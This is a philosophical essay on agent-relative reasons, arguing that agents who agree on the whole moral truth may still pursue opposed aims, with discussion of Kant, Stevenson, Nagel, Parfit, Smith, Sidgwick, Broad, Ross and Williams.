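# Agent-Relative Reasons and Why Agreement on Moral Truth Need Not Produce Shared Aims

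## The argument from moral agreement to shared aims

An agent-relative reason is a reason whose general statement refers back to the person who has it. The fact that an act would help the agent's own child is one example, while the fact that it would relieve someone's pain, no matter whose, is an agent-neutral reason. Philosophers disagree about whether any basic moral reasons are agent-relative and how much weight such reasons carry. The answers affect the old hope that people who knew the truth about morality would want the same things. If part of that truth is agent-relative, people could agree on all of it and still want incompatible outcomes.

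Kant jokes about this sort of agreement in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (remark to §4, 5:28). King Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V both wanted Milan, and Francis supposedly pledged, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also." Kant pairs this with a line from a satirical poem about a husband and wife who are ruining themselves in marvellous harmony, since she wants whatever he wants. The story about Francis is historically doubtful. O'Toole (2017) looked for the origin of the quip in *Quote*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and the earliest version found was from 1853, with Charles as the speaker.

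Kant argued against philosophers who thought that the pursuit of happiness could serve as a universal moral law because everyone desires happiness. Everyone may well follow the same maxim, he replied, but each person then has a different object, his or her own welfare, and these objects are compatible only by accident. If the maxim becomes a law, "the extreme opposite of harmony will follow". Kant concluded that self-love cannot be a moral law. That conclusion needs further argument, but it is already clear that two people can accept exactly the same principle and be set against each other by it.

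### Moral facts and convergence in belief

The people who hope that moral knowledge will bring unity are mainly moral realists. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, divides moral realism into three claims: moral judgements can be true or false, at least some of them are true, and their truth does not depend on human perceptions, attitudes or practices. Most realists add that people can know some of these truths.

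Many of the truths at issue concern normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an action whether or not they move the agent. For example, a drug's side effects count against taking it even if the patient does not know about them or does not care.

Persistent moral disagreement seems to threaten realism. Many philosophers, including realists, accept what Hassan calls the Convergence Thesis, that realism is false if there are fundamental moral disagreements. A disagreement is fundamental if it would survive among people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the relevant non-moral facts. Sarah McGrath does not accept the thesis, but a realist who does has to predict that people's moral beliefs would converge under good enough conditions, except perhaps on small matters such as whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity.

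Some realists think history already shows this happening. Michael Smith points out that moral argument has helped to resolve disputes that once looked as entrenched as any today, and thinks the best explanation is that people were getting closer to moral truths. Michael Huemer makes the same case on a larger scale, arguing that slavery, for example, ended because it was unjust. He cites changes of opinion on war, slavery, torture and women's suffrage that have reached almost every country and have sped up over the last two centuries.

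Hassan replies that agreement has many causes besides truth. Good speakers win with bad arguments, and people fall in with the majority. In a 1936 experiment by Muzafer Sherif, subjects in a dark room saw a spot of light move in quite different ways, but their reports converged once they had to describe the movement to the group. And in many moral arguments, the losing side was in no position to object. Bernard Williams had a deeper doubt. He allowed that ethical outlooks might well converge, but thought it would be wrong to explain this by saying that the way things are had guided them, as one can in science.

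This objection to the inference from history seems right, because the historical record alone cannot show that people came to agree because their moral views were true. But the objection does not refute the claim that people would converge if they were rational and informed, which is the claim that matters for the hope of unity.

Even if the realists are correct about convergence, agreement on Huemer's examples does not settle whether a father may save his own child ahead of two strangers. Those examples are practices that anyone, anywhere, can work to abolish. Smith goes further and predicts a convergence "in our desires under conditions of full rationality". How we read that phrase matters a great deal, because Francis and Charles have the same desire if the desire is to own Milan, but different desires if Francis wants Francis to own it and Charles wants Charles to.

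### Agreement in belief and agreement in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979) supplied the terms for this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true. They disagree in attitude when no outcome would satisfy the attitudes of both, where attitudes include desires, plans, intentions and any other way of being for or against something. Stevenson usually added that at least one of them must have a motive to change the other's mind. Later writers often drop this condition because people can disagree without ever having heard of each other. The looser version is better for studying conflicts of aim.

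In one of Stevenson's examples, a boy named John wants to play football and his mother is worried about the dangers. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway. In another, a union and a company are arguing over wages. They might settle every factual question, including how much the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford. Stevenson held that if their aims still diverged, the ethical issue would remain unresolved.

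Stevenson was not a realist. He held that a moral judgement consists at least partly in an attitude, so people whose attitudes clash have not reached moral agreement. Realists cannot accept this. They think the facts include moral facts, so a union and a company that agreed on all the facts, including what a just wage would be, would have no moral question left to argue about. But realists can still distinguish disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. They can therefore allow that people might agree completely in moral belief and still disagree in attitude, a combination that Stevenson's theory tends to rule out.

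Sometimes it is easy to explain why people who agree on the moral truth have conflicting aims. Perhaps John knows that he ought to stay off the field but is too weak-willed to do it. It would be harder to explain a case in which Francis and Charles both know the whole moral truth, both do what it requires, and both march on Milan.

Two agents' aims are opposed only when the agents cannot both fully achieve them, so wanting different things is not in itself a sign of conflict. David Lewis made this point with Jack Sprat and his wife from the nursery rhyme. If both prefer fat meat, they will quarrel over it even though their desires are alike, but if he prefers lean, both can have what they want.

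### The four premises

With these terms in place, the argument from agreement to harmony runs as follows.

1. There are moral facts.
2. Well-placed agents, meaning rational and informed agents with time to reflect, come to know those facts.
3. Agents who know the moral facts act on them.
4. The moral facts give every agent the same aims.

Therefore well-placed agents pursue the same aims.

An aim here is an outcome that an agent should bring about according to a moral theory. Agents share aims when the true theory ranks outcomes the same way for all of them.

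Nearly all the debate is about whether moral facts exist, whether we can know them and whether they can motivate us, because these are the points on which realists and their opponents disagree. The premise about aims concerns the content of morality, which none of the three parts of realism specifies. One realist may hold that everyone ought to maximise total happiness, and another that everyone ought to put their own family first. Each can regard their own principle as true no matter what anyone thinks.

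The word "objective" may help to hide the gap. In 1970 Thomas Nagel used "objective" for what philosophers now call agent-neutral reasons and "subjective" for agent-relative ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. A reason can be objective in the realist's sense, because it holds whatever anyone believes or wants, and also subjective in Nagel's sense, because its general statement mentions the agent who has it. Someone who confuses the two senses will think that the premise about aims follows from the premise about facts.

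People can agree on the moral truth without sharing aims, as a single case shows. In *Noncognitivism and agent-centered norms*, Ayars and Rosen (2021) discuss a race between Tom and Harry that each would be best off winning. Suppose the whole truth about what people should do is Rational Egoism, the view that everyone should do what is best for himself or herself, and that Tom and Harry both know this and live by it. Then Tom tries to make Tom win, while Harry tries to make Harry win.

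The runners, Tom and Harry, do not disagree if they are consistent egoists, even though each says "I should win". Tom accepts that Harry should win, because that would be best for Harry, and Harry likewise accepts that Tom should win. They can agree on every claim about who should do what. Ayars and Rosen contrast the egoist with the egomaniac, who thinks that everyone should do what is best for *him*. Two egomaniacs would have a real disagreement in belief, and at least one of them would be mistaken.

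A moral theory works like a table with one row for each agent, and each row ranks outcomes from best to worst. The true theory T assigns each agent *i* a ranking T(*i*). Convergence in belief means that everyone accepts T, and agents who act on that knowledge each follow their own row. They share aims only if T(*i*) = T(*j*) for every pair of agents, and only the premise about aims supplies this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes egoism in much the same way, as a theory that gives each agent a separate ranking of better and worse.

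Few philosophers think that egoism is true, but it is a simple example of a structure that much milder views share. If a norm requires people to keep their own promises, you must keep yours and your neighbour must keep hers, and the norm leaves open whether you should care about her record. You and your neighbour would share a goal if the norm instead required everyone to see to it that promises are kept, whoever made them. Derek Parfit used this contrast to classify whole moral theories, calling a theory agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that talk of aims suits some theories better than others, because some moral principles limit how people may pursue their ends without setting any end.

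The argument's conclusion might be true even without the premise about aims. Tom, for example, might prefer a quiet afternoon to a medal. People with different aims often live side by side without trouble, and Kant granted that selfish purposes sometimes happen to coincide. But such a coincidence would not result from moral knowledge, and it could end when circumstances changed. Anyone who predicts harmony because they expect future people or artificial minds to know the moral truth is also relying on the premise about aims.

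### Whether moral belief motivates by itself

The premise that agents act on what they know is itself controversial. Internalists about moral motivation hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something necessarily has at least some motivation to do it. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, also calls this the Practicality Requirement. Externalists deny this and hold that a moral belief motivates only in combination with a separate desire, such as the desire to do what is right, which most people have but some lack.

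Stevenson was an internalist and wrote that goodness must have "a magnetism". He asked readers to imagine a man who seems fully persuaded that what he did was wrong and is keener to do it again for that very reason. His listeners would doubt that he agreed with them. They would probably think he was mocking conventional morality and meant that the act was really all right. Externalists find such people more believable. Someone could fully understand that an act is wrong and not care, and people in a deep depression often still acknowledge duties that no longer motivate them at all.

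Realists hold that a moral judgement is a belief about an independent fact. If beliefs motivate people only in combination with a desire, it is hard to see how such a judgement could motivate anyone by itself. Expressivists, who hold that moral and other normative statements express states of mind such as plans or approval, have a ready answer. In the version that Dreier examines, to judge that someone ought to do something in certain circumstances is roughly to plan to do it in those circumstances, and a plan is already a motivational state. Realists have to either argue that some beliefs can motivate without a desire, or accept externalism and attribute the reliable link between moral judgement and action to a common desire to do right.

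The argument about shared aims does not depend on whether internalists or externalists are right. From here on, we will assume that agents do what they know they have most reason to do. An internalist can explain this by the nature of moral judgement, together with enough strength of will. An externalist can suppose that all the agents have a strong desire to do what is right. Real people often fall short of this assumption, and a good deal of actual conflict results. But if two agents who meet it still clash, ignorance, weakness and indifference cannot be the cause, so the likely explanation is the content of morality.

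The assumption should be only that knowledge of one's own reasons motivates, since knowledge of other people's reasons need not. Ayars and Rosen trace the importance of this distinction to a 1957 paper by Brian Medlin. Medlin supposed that to judge that someone should do something is to want that person to do it. An egoist who judges that Tom should win and that Harry should win would then want each to beat the other, so Medlin concluded that nobody can coherently accept egoism. Dreier replied in 1996 that Medlin's account of judgement was wrong. On Dreier's account, the egoist prefers to *be* someone who does what is best for himself or herself, and approves of Tom's winning only in the sense that it would make Tom someone of that sort too. Ayars and Rosen argue that this repair fails when extended to other theories, and they suspect that there may be something odd about egoism after all.

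Realists can avoid the tangle because they take the judgement that Harry should win to be a belief, and someone can hold that belief without wanting Harry to win. But they must not then include that desire in the premise about motivation. If recognising another person's reason always brought with it a desire that the person succeed, Charles would have to start hoping for a French Milan as soon as he saw that Francis had good reason to take it. The premise about motivation would then already include what the premise about aims was meant to add.

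## What makes a reason agent-relative

Suppose you have a reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. It might matter only that the call would make *someone* happy, in which case you would have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy it equally. Or it might matter that she is your friend, and then phoning the stranger would be no substitute.

Thomas Nagel gave a formal test for telling these reasons apart in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Nagel thought that every reason rests on a general principle about all persons *p* and all acts or events *A*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reason to phone could rest on either of these:

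- If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

The letter *p* stands for whoever has the reason. It has to come after "then" in both principles, because a reason is always a reason for somebody. But in the principle about friends, it also comes before "then", in the statement of what the reason is. Nagel called a *p* in that position a free-agent variable. Reasons that contain one are agent-relative, and the rest are agent-neutral.

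The variable determines who else has a reason to help. If your phone is broken and your neighbour's works, the principle about happiness gives your neighbour the same reason to call that you had, but the principle about friends gives your neighbour a reason only if the woman is your neighbour's friend too. Nagel went on to argue that all genuine reasons are agent-neutral, but that claim is not part of the definition.

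Every reason refers back to the agent in a trivial sense, since people only have reason to do what they are able to do. If you cannot swim, you have no reason to dive in after a drowning child. If this were enough to make a reason agent-relative, all reasons would be agent-relative and the distinction would be useless. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2009), in *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, raises the challenge that all reasons might refer to particular agents and finds a possible defence in Jonathan Dancy's distinction between favourers and enablers. The child's danger favours diving in, while your ability to swim is an enabler, a condition that must hold for the danger to be a reason for you.

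### Common aims and different aims

Derek Parfit's test in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is whether a theory gives everyone the same aims. These must be ultimate aims. As Hammerton points out in *Relativized Rankings* (2020), you might best reduce lying by punishing liars while I do it by rewarding honesty, but we would still share the ultimate aim of reducing lying.

Parfit took this to be the same distinction as Nagel's. The two coincide if every reason is a reason to promote something, as Nagel assumed. He treated performing an act as a limiting case of promoting it. Without that assumption, the two distinctions can differ. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that an action would be a violent assault is a reason not to perform it. This principle does not refer back to the agent, so the reason counts as agent-neutral. Yet it does not follow that anyone has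 a reason to reduce the number of assaults. If you could prevent two assaults by committing one, the principle would give you a reason not to commit yours, but no reason to prevent the others.

By Parfit's test, the rule "Each agent must not kill innocent people" looks agent-relative. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, classifies it that way because it gives different people different aims: Alfred's is to avoid killing anyone himself, and Sita's is to avoid killing anyone herself. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling reached the same verdict by rewriting every rule in the form "each *x* must ensure that …" and checking whether *x* appears again after "that". It does in the ban on killing, which becomes "each *x* must ensure that *x* does not kill". Hammerton objects that the rewriting changes the rule. Suppose Lee shoots at the President, meaning to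 kill him, and misses only because the President turns his head. Lee has not killed the President, but it would be odd to say that Lee *ensured* this.

In 1987, Philip Pettit defined a reason as agent-relative if nobody can state it in full without a pronoun that refers back to the person who has it, as in "the action is in his interest" or "it is to the advantage of his children". This is a useful rule of thumb, but it depends too much on wording. The fact that a beer now would make me happy may be the same fact as that a beer at 6:13 p.m. on 17 January 2005 would make a certain named person happy, which can be stated without a pronoun. Hammerton also thinks that Pettit's definition gives the wrong result for the rule that everyone must ensure that parents care for their children, because the rule contains "their" but gives everyone the same aim.

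Nagel's test can also classify a theory as agent-relative when conflict is unlikely. An example is the theory that everyone should do what they can *expect* to produce the most happiness, rather than what will in fact produce the most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this theory as agent-relative because the expectations are the agent's own. But two people who followed it and had the same evidence would expect the same things and work for the same outcomes.

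Parfit's test suits our question better, because we want to know whether people who know the moral truth would try to bring about the same outcomes. The dispute over how to classify bans on assault or killing therefore matters less than it seems to. At most, such a ban gives each of us a different aim, and we can all achieve our aims at once by leaving each other alone. Reasons to favour one's own child are a bigger problem, because two parents can both act on them perfectly and still hinder each other.

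### A theory as an assignment of rankings

We described a moral theory T as a table that assigns each agent *i* a ranking of outcomes, T(*i*). T is therefore a function from agents to rankings, and agents share aims only if that function is constant. If Ann and Ben both accept T, they agree that Ann should act on T(Ann) and Ben on T(Ben), even if the two rankings differ.

Hammerton similarly distinguishes a weak sense of agent-relativity from a strong one, and only the strong one threatens shared aims. A theory of value is agent-relative in the weak sense if it indexes its rankings to agents, and in the strong sense if different rankings are also correct for different agents.

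T(*i*) can be defined as the order in which T gives *i* reason to bring outcomes about. It does not rank outcomes by how much they benefit *i*. If Azra and five other people are drowning, it may be better for Azra that someone rescues her and morally better that someone rescues the five. Some philosophers express the moral ranking by saying that one outcome is "better relative to" an agent. Mark Schroeder complains that he does not understand what this means, but the definition of T(*i*) does not require the phrase.

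Even exact duplicates can have opposed aims. Suppose A and B have the same character, memories and moral beliefs, and wake up in identical rooms. Both have swallowed a poison, and there is only one dose of the antidote. Call the outcome in which A survives *a* and the outcome in which B survives *b*. If the true theory gives every agent special reason to preserve itself, then T(A) ranks *a* above *b*, and T(B) does the reverse.

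Neither is missing any information, and neither is more selfish than the other. Both would describe what they want by saying "I want to survive."

A theory can treat the duplicates alike and also give them the same aims only if it puts neither outcome above the other. Treating them alike means that swapping A and B throughout T(A) must produce T(B). So if T(A) puts *a* above *b*, T(B) must put *b* above *a*. But if the two rankings are also identical, T(A) must put *b* above *a* as well, which is a contradiction. The same happens if we start with *b* above *a*. Impartial theories rank the two survivors equally. If each duplicate has even slightly more reason to save itself, a theory that treats them alike must give them opposed rankings.

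### Smith's claim that rational agents converge

Michael Smith's prediction that our desires would converge if we were fully rational seems to rule out agent-relative reasons. He made it in *The Moral Problem* (1994), and *The Refined Moral Problem* (2023) restates the view behind it, that moral judgements are beliefs about our reasons and that these beliefs amount to beliefs about what we would all converge on desiring if we were fully rational. For Smith, a fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that are as coherent and unified as possible.

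Smith wanted convergence to keep morality objective. People can have perfectly coherent desires and still want very different things for their own sake. If what is desirable depended on these individual differences, the moral facts would vary from person to person. Agreement among all actual people would not be enough either. Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that if everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, that would still be an accident, and people in another possible world might all want something else. So the convergence claim has to cover every possible rational agent.

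Smith now thinks the 1994 argument for this claim fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each revise their beliefs and desires until everything fits together. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, with a morality of duties and constraints. Each has considered the other's premises and found grounds to reject them. We would have to know whose premises were credible to say which of them is the ideal reasoner, and Smith could not explain what makes premises credible without assuming what ideal reasoners would converge on. He still believes in convergence but now argues for it from the nature of agency.

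Even if some such argument works, we still need to know what rational agents converge on. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith describes someone on a beach who can save either two drowning strangers or their own drowning child. He allows that there is a reason to save people in general and also what he calls a *de se* reason, one about oneself, thought of as oneself: "There is a reason to save my child in particular." Every rational parent might recognise this reason and have the corresponding desire.

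In *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, Nathan Howard (2024) asks whether such parents would want the same thing. Two runners who both say "I want to win" want the same thing only in a shallow sense, because no result could satisfy them both. Howard then changes the beach example so that two children are drowning, each with a parent on the shore, and there is only one life-preserver. Each parent has a reason that begins "It's my child", and these reasons support incompatible rescues.

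Howard argues that this leaves Smith with an awkward choice. If ideal desires converge on the same events, then it must be equally desirable for either child to survive. A bystander might see it that way, but this view leaves out the parents' special reasons. If the desires converge only in the sense that each parent wants "my child" to live, the parents keep their special reasons but are still in conflict.

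This seems right, so convergence in desire supports the argument for shared aims only if the desires make no reference to the person who has them, as "my child" does. Howard proposes that some aims are worthier of desire because of how the agent thinks of them. Suppose a trick of the light makes your one drowning child look like two children, yours and a stranger's. "Save my child" is then a worthier aim than "save that stranger's child", although both aims are about the same child. This may preserve Smith's idea that desirability is not relative to anyone, but the two parents' aims still conflict, because both have the worthier sort of aim and there is only one life-preserver.

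Smith now thinks that the nature of agency supports a theory of duties and constraints, which philosophers can restate as a ranking of outcomes. But Hammerton points out that the ranking must then differ from agent to agent. If Smith's new argument succeeds, all rational agents will accept a theory that gives them different aims.

### What agent-relativity is not

A claim about someone's agent-relative reasons is true or false regardless of who makes it. On Howard's beach, both parents and any stranger can truly say that you have special reason to save your child. Hammerton adds that the other parent must accept that you act correctly if you do so, even though, from that parent's position, it would have been better if you had not. People often confuse agent-relativity with what Nicholas Sturgeon calls appraiser-relativism, the view that moral truth varies with the person judging. On that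 view, the judgement that what Hitler did was wrong could be true when one person makes it and false when another does.

An agent-relative reason also need not depend on what the agent wants. Bernard Williams called a reason internal if it depends on the agent's desires or other motives, and external if it does not. Suppose people have reason to meet their own biological needs whether or not they care about them. That reason is external, but it is still agent-relative because each person has reason to meet their own needs in particular. A moral realist can therefore accept agent-relative reasons that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Reasons could also depend on desires without giving people different aims. That would happen if Smith were right about convergence and fully rational agents all ranked outcomes in the same way.

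Agent-relative reasons can be universalised. To universalise a judgement about one person's reasons is to make the same judgement about anyone in relevantly similar circumstances, and consistent egoists like Tom and Harry do this without difficulty. Pettit complains that universalising then only means "recognizing a common structure in the essentially different properties of rightness" that guide different people. This fairly describes what A and B agree on in the antidote case, but universality never guaranteed more agreement than that.

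Shared aims do not guarantee impartiality. One of Hammerton's examples of an agent-neutral rule is that everyone must ensure that no one is disloyal to the Supreme Leader. Everyone who follows this rule has the same aim, but that aim is loyalty to one person.

Reasonable people might also have opposed aims because reason permits several moral outlooks. Shinger and Shcanlon could then each reject the other's theory without being irrational. In Gerald Postema's terminology, their principles would be deliberator-relative. But their conflict would come from a disagreement in belief, and it would end if one converted the other. The parents on the beach already accept the same theory, so conversion could not end their conflict. An agent-relative theory might even be one that no rational person could reject, as some egoists would like to say of egoism.

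### Impartial reasons for partiality

Much ordinary favouritism is compatible with shared aims. Parents usually know their own children best and are nearby when something goes wrong, so children in general may do better if parents concentrate on their own. Someone whose only ultimate aim was the welfare of all children could recommend partiality for this reason. C. D. Broad described this structure in 1942, long before anyone used the term "agent-neutral". In a passage that Hammerton quotes, Broad imagines a single state of affairs "at which everyone ought to aim as an ultimate end". People may then pursue different immediate ends, but only so far as this is the best way to secure the common one.

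Impartial theories can also treat partiality as good in itself. Perhaps parents' love and care for their own children makes the world better in its own right, not just by making the children healthier. In that case everyone has reason to want more parental care, whoever provides it. Howard compares this with the case for paid parental leave, which governments can defend by its benefits to society without mentioning parents' special reasons to care for their own children.

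We can distinguish these views from an agent-relative one by asking whether you should neglect your own child if that would lead two other parents to care for theirs. Suppose the children are all equally needy. If partiality is only a means to children's welfare, you should neglect yours, because two children will be better off and one worse off. If parental care is good in itself, you should still neglect yours, because there will be more parental care overall. An agent-relative theory can imply that you should look after your own child anyway. It would also imply that the other two parents have reason to hope you neglect your child.

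Hammerton tests this with a case in which a brown snake has bitten Kimbo's daughter and two other children. Kimbo has one dose of antivenom. His daughter needs all of it, while each of the others needs only half, and he could let their parents give it to them. Many people think he ought to save his daughter, although this means fewer children live and fewer parents save their children. Neither of the impartial accounts can easily explain that judgement.

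A view can be agent-relative even if it gives limited weight to the special reason to save one's own child. It might hold, for example, that Kimbo should save his daughter when two other children are at stake but not when a thousand are. Agent-relativity is clearest when the numbers are equal. Other things being equal, an impartial theory is then indifferent between your neglecting your child and another parent neglecting theirs, whereas even a weak special reason favours caring for your own.

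A defender of common aims might reply that some kinds of neglect are worse than others. Perhaps neglecting a child to get other parents to behave better is especially bad, and everyone should aim to minimise that kind first. Tom Dougherty and Kieran Setiya have similarly proposed that killing someone to prevent more killings is a different act from killing out of revenge, and that we could all aim to prevent the first kind before the second. Hammerton answers with a case in which nobody kills to prevent killings. I can ensure either that I do not kill someone in revenge or that you do not. The ban on killing requires me to ensure that I do not, which the proposed common aim cannot explain. Likewise, if I can prevent either my own lazy neglect of my child or your equally lazy neglect of yours, a special duty requires me to prevent mine first, but an aim we share equally gives me no reason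 to.

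## Reasons to favour oneself, one's projects and one's family

Philosophers have defended several kinds of agent-relative reasons, including a parent's special reason to look after their own child. Others concern people's own happiness, the work they have chosen, and those to whom they have made promises or owe favours. Several of these philosophers were firm realists, who thought that such reasons were part of the truth about what people should do. Others were not realists or did not commit themselves, but a realist can still use their arguments.

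### Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian at Cambridge and a realist, claimed in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) to see as clearly as any axiom of arithmetic that it was right to do what would ultimately produce the most happiness for everyone. On its own, this principle would give everyone the same aim. But Sidgwick also thought it irrational for people to sacrifice their own happiness to any other end. Philosophers call these two convictions his dualism of practical reason.

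The second conviction rests on the separateness of persons. Sidgwick wrote that it would be contrary to common sense to deny that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental". Each person is concerned with the quality of their own life in a way that they are not concerned with the quality of other people's lives. Sidgwick did not see how anyone could prove that this difference is irrelevant to what a person should ultimately aim at.

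Sidgwick thought there was an argument that could move some egoists. If an egoist claims that his happiness is good in itself, as part of the good of the universe, he has to admit that your equal happiness is just as good. But he can instead claim only that his happiness is the rational end *for him*, which implies only that you have the same reason to pursue your own.

The two principles would never conflict in practice if doing one's duty were always in one's interest. A God who rewarded virtue and punished vice could ensure this, giving even a selfish person good reason to promote the general happiness. Sidgwick looked for an intuition that virtue will be rewarded and found only a wish that it should be. Without such a guarantee, he thought, our intuitions about what is reasonable contain "an ultimate and fundamental contradiction". He did not want people to abandon morality, since duty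 and self-interest usually agree and sympathy also moves us. But when they conflict, practical reason would be "divided against itself" and our choice would have to depend on non-rational impulses.

On Sidgwick's view, every agent has two rankings of outcomes. One ranks them by total happiness and is the same for everybody, while the other ranks them by the agent's own happiness. People who knew the whole truth could therefore share the aim of maximizing total happiness, but reason would not require them to pursue it when it conflicted with their own interests.

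The egoistic half of the dualism is the easier one to attack. Schultz, in a review of *The Point of View of the Universe*, a 2014 book on Sidgwick by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, points out that Sidgwick's axiom of prudence does not establish egoism. The axiom forbids preferring a smaller present good to a larger future one, and someone who cared equally about everybody could accept it. The case for egoism therefore has to rest mostly on the separateness of persons, which does not obviously support a principle as strong as Sidgwick's. It might justify giving my own happiness extra weight without making every sacrifice of it irrational. De Lazari-Radek and Singer want to drop the egoistic half because they think evolution explains its appeal.

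### Broad and Ross on special obligations

In *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines* (1942), C. D. Broad wrote that hardly anyone would accept egoism as a moral theory. He thought common sense condemns egoism as grossly immoral and regards complete altruism as quixotic. It also resists what he called neutralism, the view that people have no special duty to themselves or to others as such and should simply maximise the balance of good experiences over bad ones.

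Broad called the common-sense view "self-referential altruism". It is altruistic because it holds that people should sometimes sacrifice their happiness, and even their lives, for others. It is self-referential because which others have the strongest claim depends on who the agent is. Broad pictured each person at the centre of concentric circles. The innermost circle contains parents, children, close friends and benefactors, and the outermost contains the people and animals to whom we owe only common humanity.

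He also explained what it means for one obligation to be more urgent than another. My obligation to Alice is more urgent than my obligation to Bill if I should secure a certain minimum for Alice before I consider Bill, and the higher that minimum, the greater the difference in urgency. This priority is limited, so a mother might have to see that her son has enough to eat before she thinks about the boy next door, but she would not have to buy her son a piano first.

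Broad gave an example involving two countries then at war. According to common sense, an Englishman may have a duty to sacrifice his life for England but has no such duty to Germany, and the reverse is true of a German. Broad observed that the saner citizens of both countries accepted both claims. He took this as a sign of a "genuine and objective, though limited, obligation" rather than a prejudice in favour of one's own nation.

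The example shows that people can agree about their duties and fight each other because of them, but it is weaker evidence that the duties are real. Broad granted that societies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group, but not for outsiders, would tend to outlast other societies, whether or not their moral beliefs were true. He was also not clearly a realist in this essay, since he left open whether the word "good" names a characteristic of things or whether sentences containing it merely express emotions or give commands.

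Opposed aims do not require self-interest, as Broad's description of pure altruism shows. On this view, each person's only ultimate duty is to benefit everyone else. In a group of a hundred people, you and I would each aim at the good of ninety-nine, and ninety-eight of those would be the same people. But if only you and I needed the last dose of a medicine, I would have to try to give it to you and you would have to try to give it to me.

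W. D. Ross, a moral realist, argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) against G. E. Moore's theory that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. On that theory, the only morally significant relation my neighbours have to me is that I might be able to benefit them. But a neighbour may also be someone I made a promise to, someone I owe money, or my friend, child or spouse. He thought Moore had overlooked "the highly personal character of duty".

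Each of these relations gives rise to what Ross called a prima facie duty, which would be my actual duty if no other morally significant fact counted against it. Some of these duties rest on what people have done. Duties of fidelity come from my promises, duties of reparation from wrongs I have committed, and duties of gratitude from services others have done for me. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts duties owed only to certain people with natural duties, which we owe to everyone simply as persons.

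Ross tested his theory with a case in which I could do exactly as much good by helping a stranger as by keeping a promise. Moore's theory implies that it does not matter which I do, but Ross had no doubt that I should keep the promise. He also thought that other duties can outweigh a promise. If I have agreed to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, I may break the appointment to prevent a serious accident, because relieving distress is then the weightier duty.

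Ross held that a prima facie duty is an objective fact about a situation, and that our main moral convictions are knowledge rather than opinion. He admitted that he could not prove this to someone who did not see it, and could only ask them to think again. That will not persuade a determined follower of Moore, but such a follower cannot fairly object to the method because, as Ross pointed out, Moore's list of goods rests on the same kind of reflection.

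Ross's duties can bring people into conflict even when nobody is favouring themselves or their family. Suppose Ann has promised Carl the last seat on a boat and Ben has promised it to Dora. Each promise binds only the person who made it. If nothing outweighs the promises, Ann should try to get the seat for Carl and Ben should try to get it for Dora.

### Projects that give a life its point

The strongest case for favouring one's own projects comes from Bernard Williams, who was not a moral realist. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), he imagined George, an unemployed chemist who strongly opposes chemical and biological weapons. George is offered a job developing them, and if he turns it down, it will go to someone who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. A utilitarian would probably tell George to take the job. Williams objected that this advice treats George's deepest commitments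 as just one more item in the calculation, when they are what his life is about.

Williams developed the point in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976). Many people have what he called ground projects, such as a vocation, a cause or a devotion to particular people, which give them a reason to go on living. An impartial theory will sometimes require them to give up these projects for the general good. Williams thought this demand unreasonable, because these projects are what make them want to be in the world at all.

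Williams thought that reasons depend on people's motives, so he would say George has a reason to refuse because of what George cares about. A realist can accept much of this. It might be true, whatever anyone thinks, that everyone has reason to pursue the projects that give their life its point.

Williams's argument is persuasive when someone would have nothing to live for without a particular project, but most of the things we do for ourselves are not like that. It gives us no special reason to protect a hobby, for example. It also does not exclude bad projects. A fanatic might live for persecuting heretics, but we would hardly conclude that he has a good reason to continue.

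Thomas Nagel tried to find room for personal projects within realism. In 1970 he had argued that all genuine reasons are agent-neutral, but he later changed his mind. In his 1979 lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity*, he still held that claims about reasons can be true or false independently of our beliefs and inclinations. But he now warned against "over-objectification", the temptation to assume that a real reason must be one we can appreciate from a completely detached standpoint. *Going Nowhere*, a paper on Nagel's ethics, finds the same combination of realism and respect for the personal point of view in his book *The View from Nowhere* (1986).

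In the book, Nagel recognised three classes of agent-relative reasons (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2009). Reasons of autonomy come from a person's own projects and limit what that person has to do for the general good. Deontological reasons, or constraints, limit what people may do to others for the general good. Reasons of obligation come from close relationships such as parenthood. Nagel was less confident about this last class and thought a purely agent-neutral theory might explain it.

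In his 1979 lectures, Nagel explained autonomy by comparing a headache with an ambition. If I have a bad headache, everyone has some reason to wish it gone. If I badly want to become a first-rate pianist, my reason to practise may be just as strong, but other people have very little reason to care whether I do. Nagel's rough explanation was that we adopt most of our ambitions but do not choose to mind pain. Anyone can see that a headache is bad, whatever their values, but you can see the point of learning all the Beethoven sonatas by heart only if you take up the ambition yourself. If you don't, you can still understand that it gives me a reason, but you don't have that reason too.

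Nagel's view is quite impartial about basic needs. If a stranger and I are both injured, the stranger's pain is much worse, and I have the only dose of painkiller, Nagel says I should give it to the stranger. So if we both knew the truth, we would agree that the stranger should have the dose. Two pianists competing for the same place at a conservatoire might have no such common aim.

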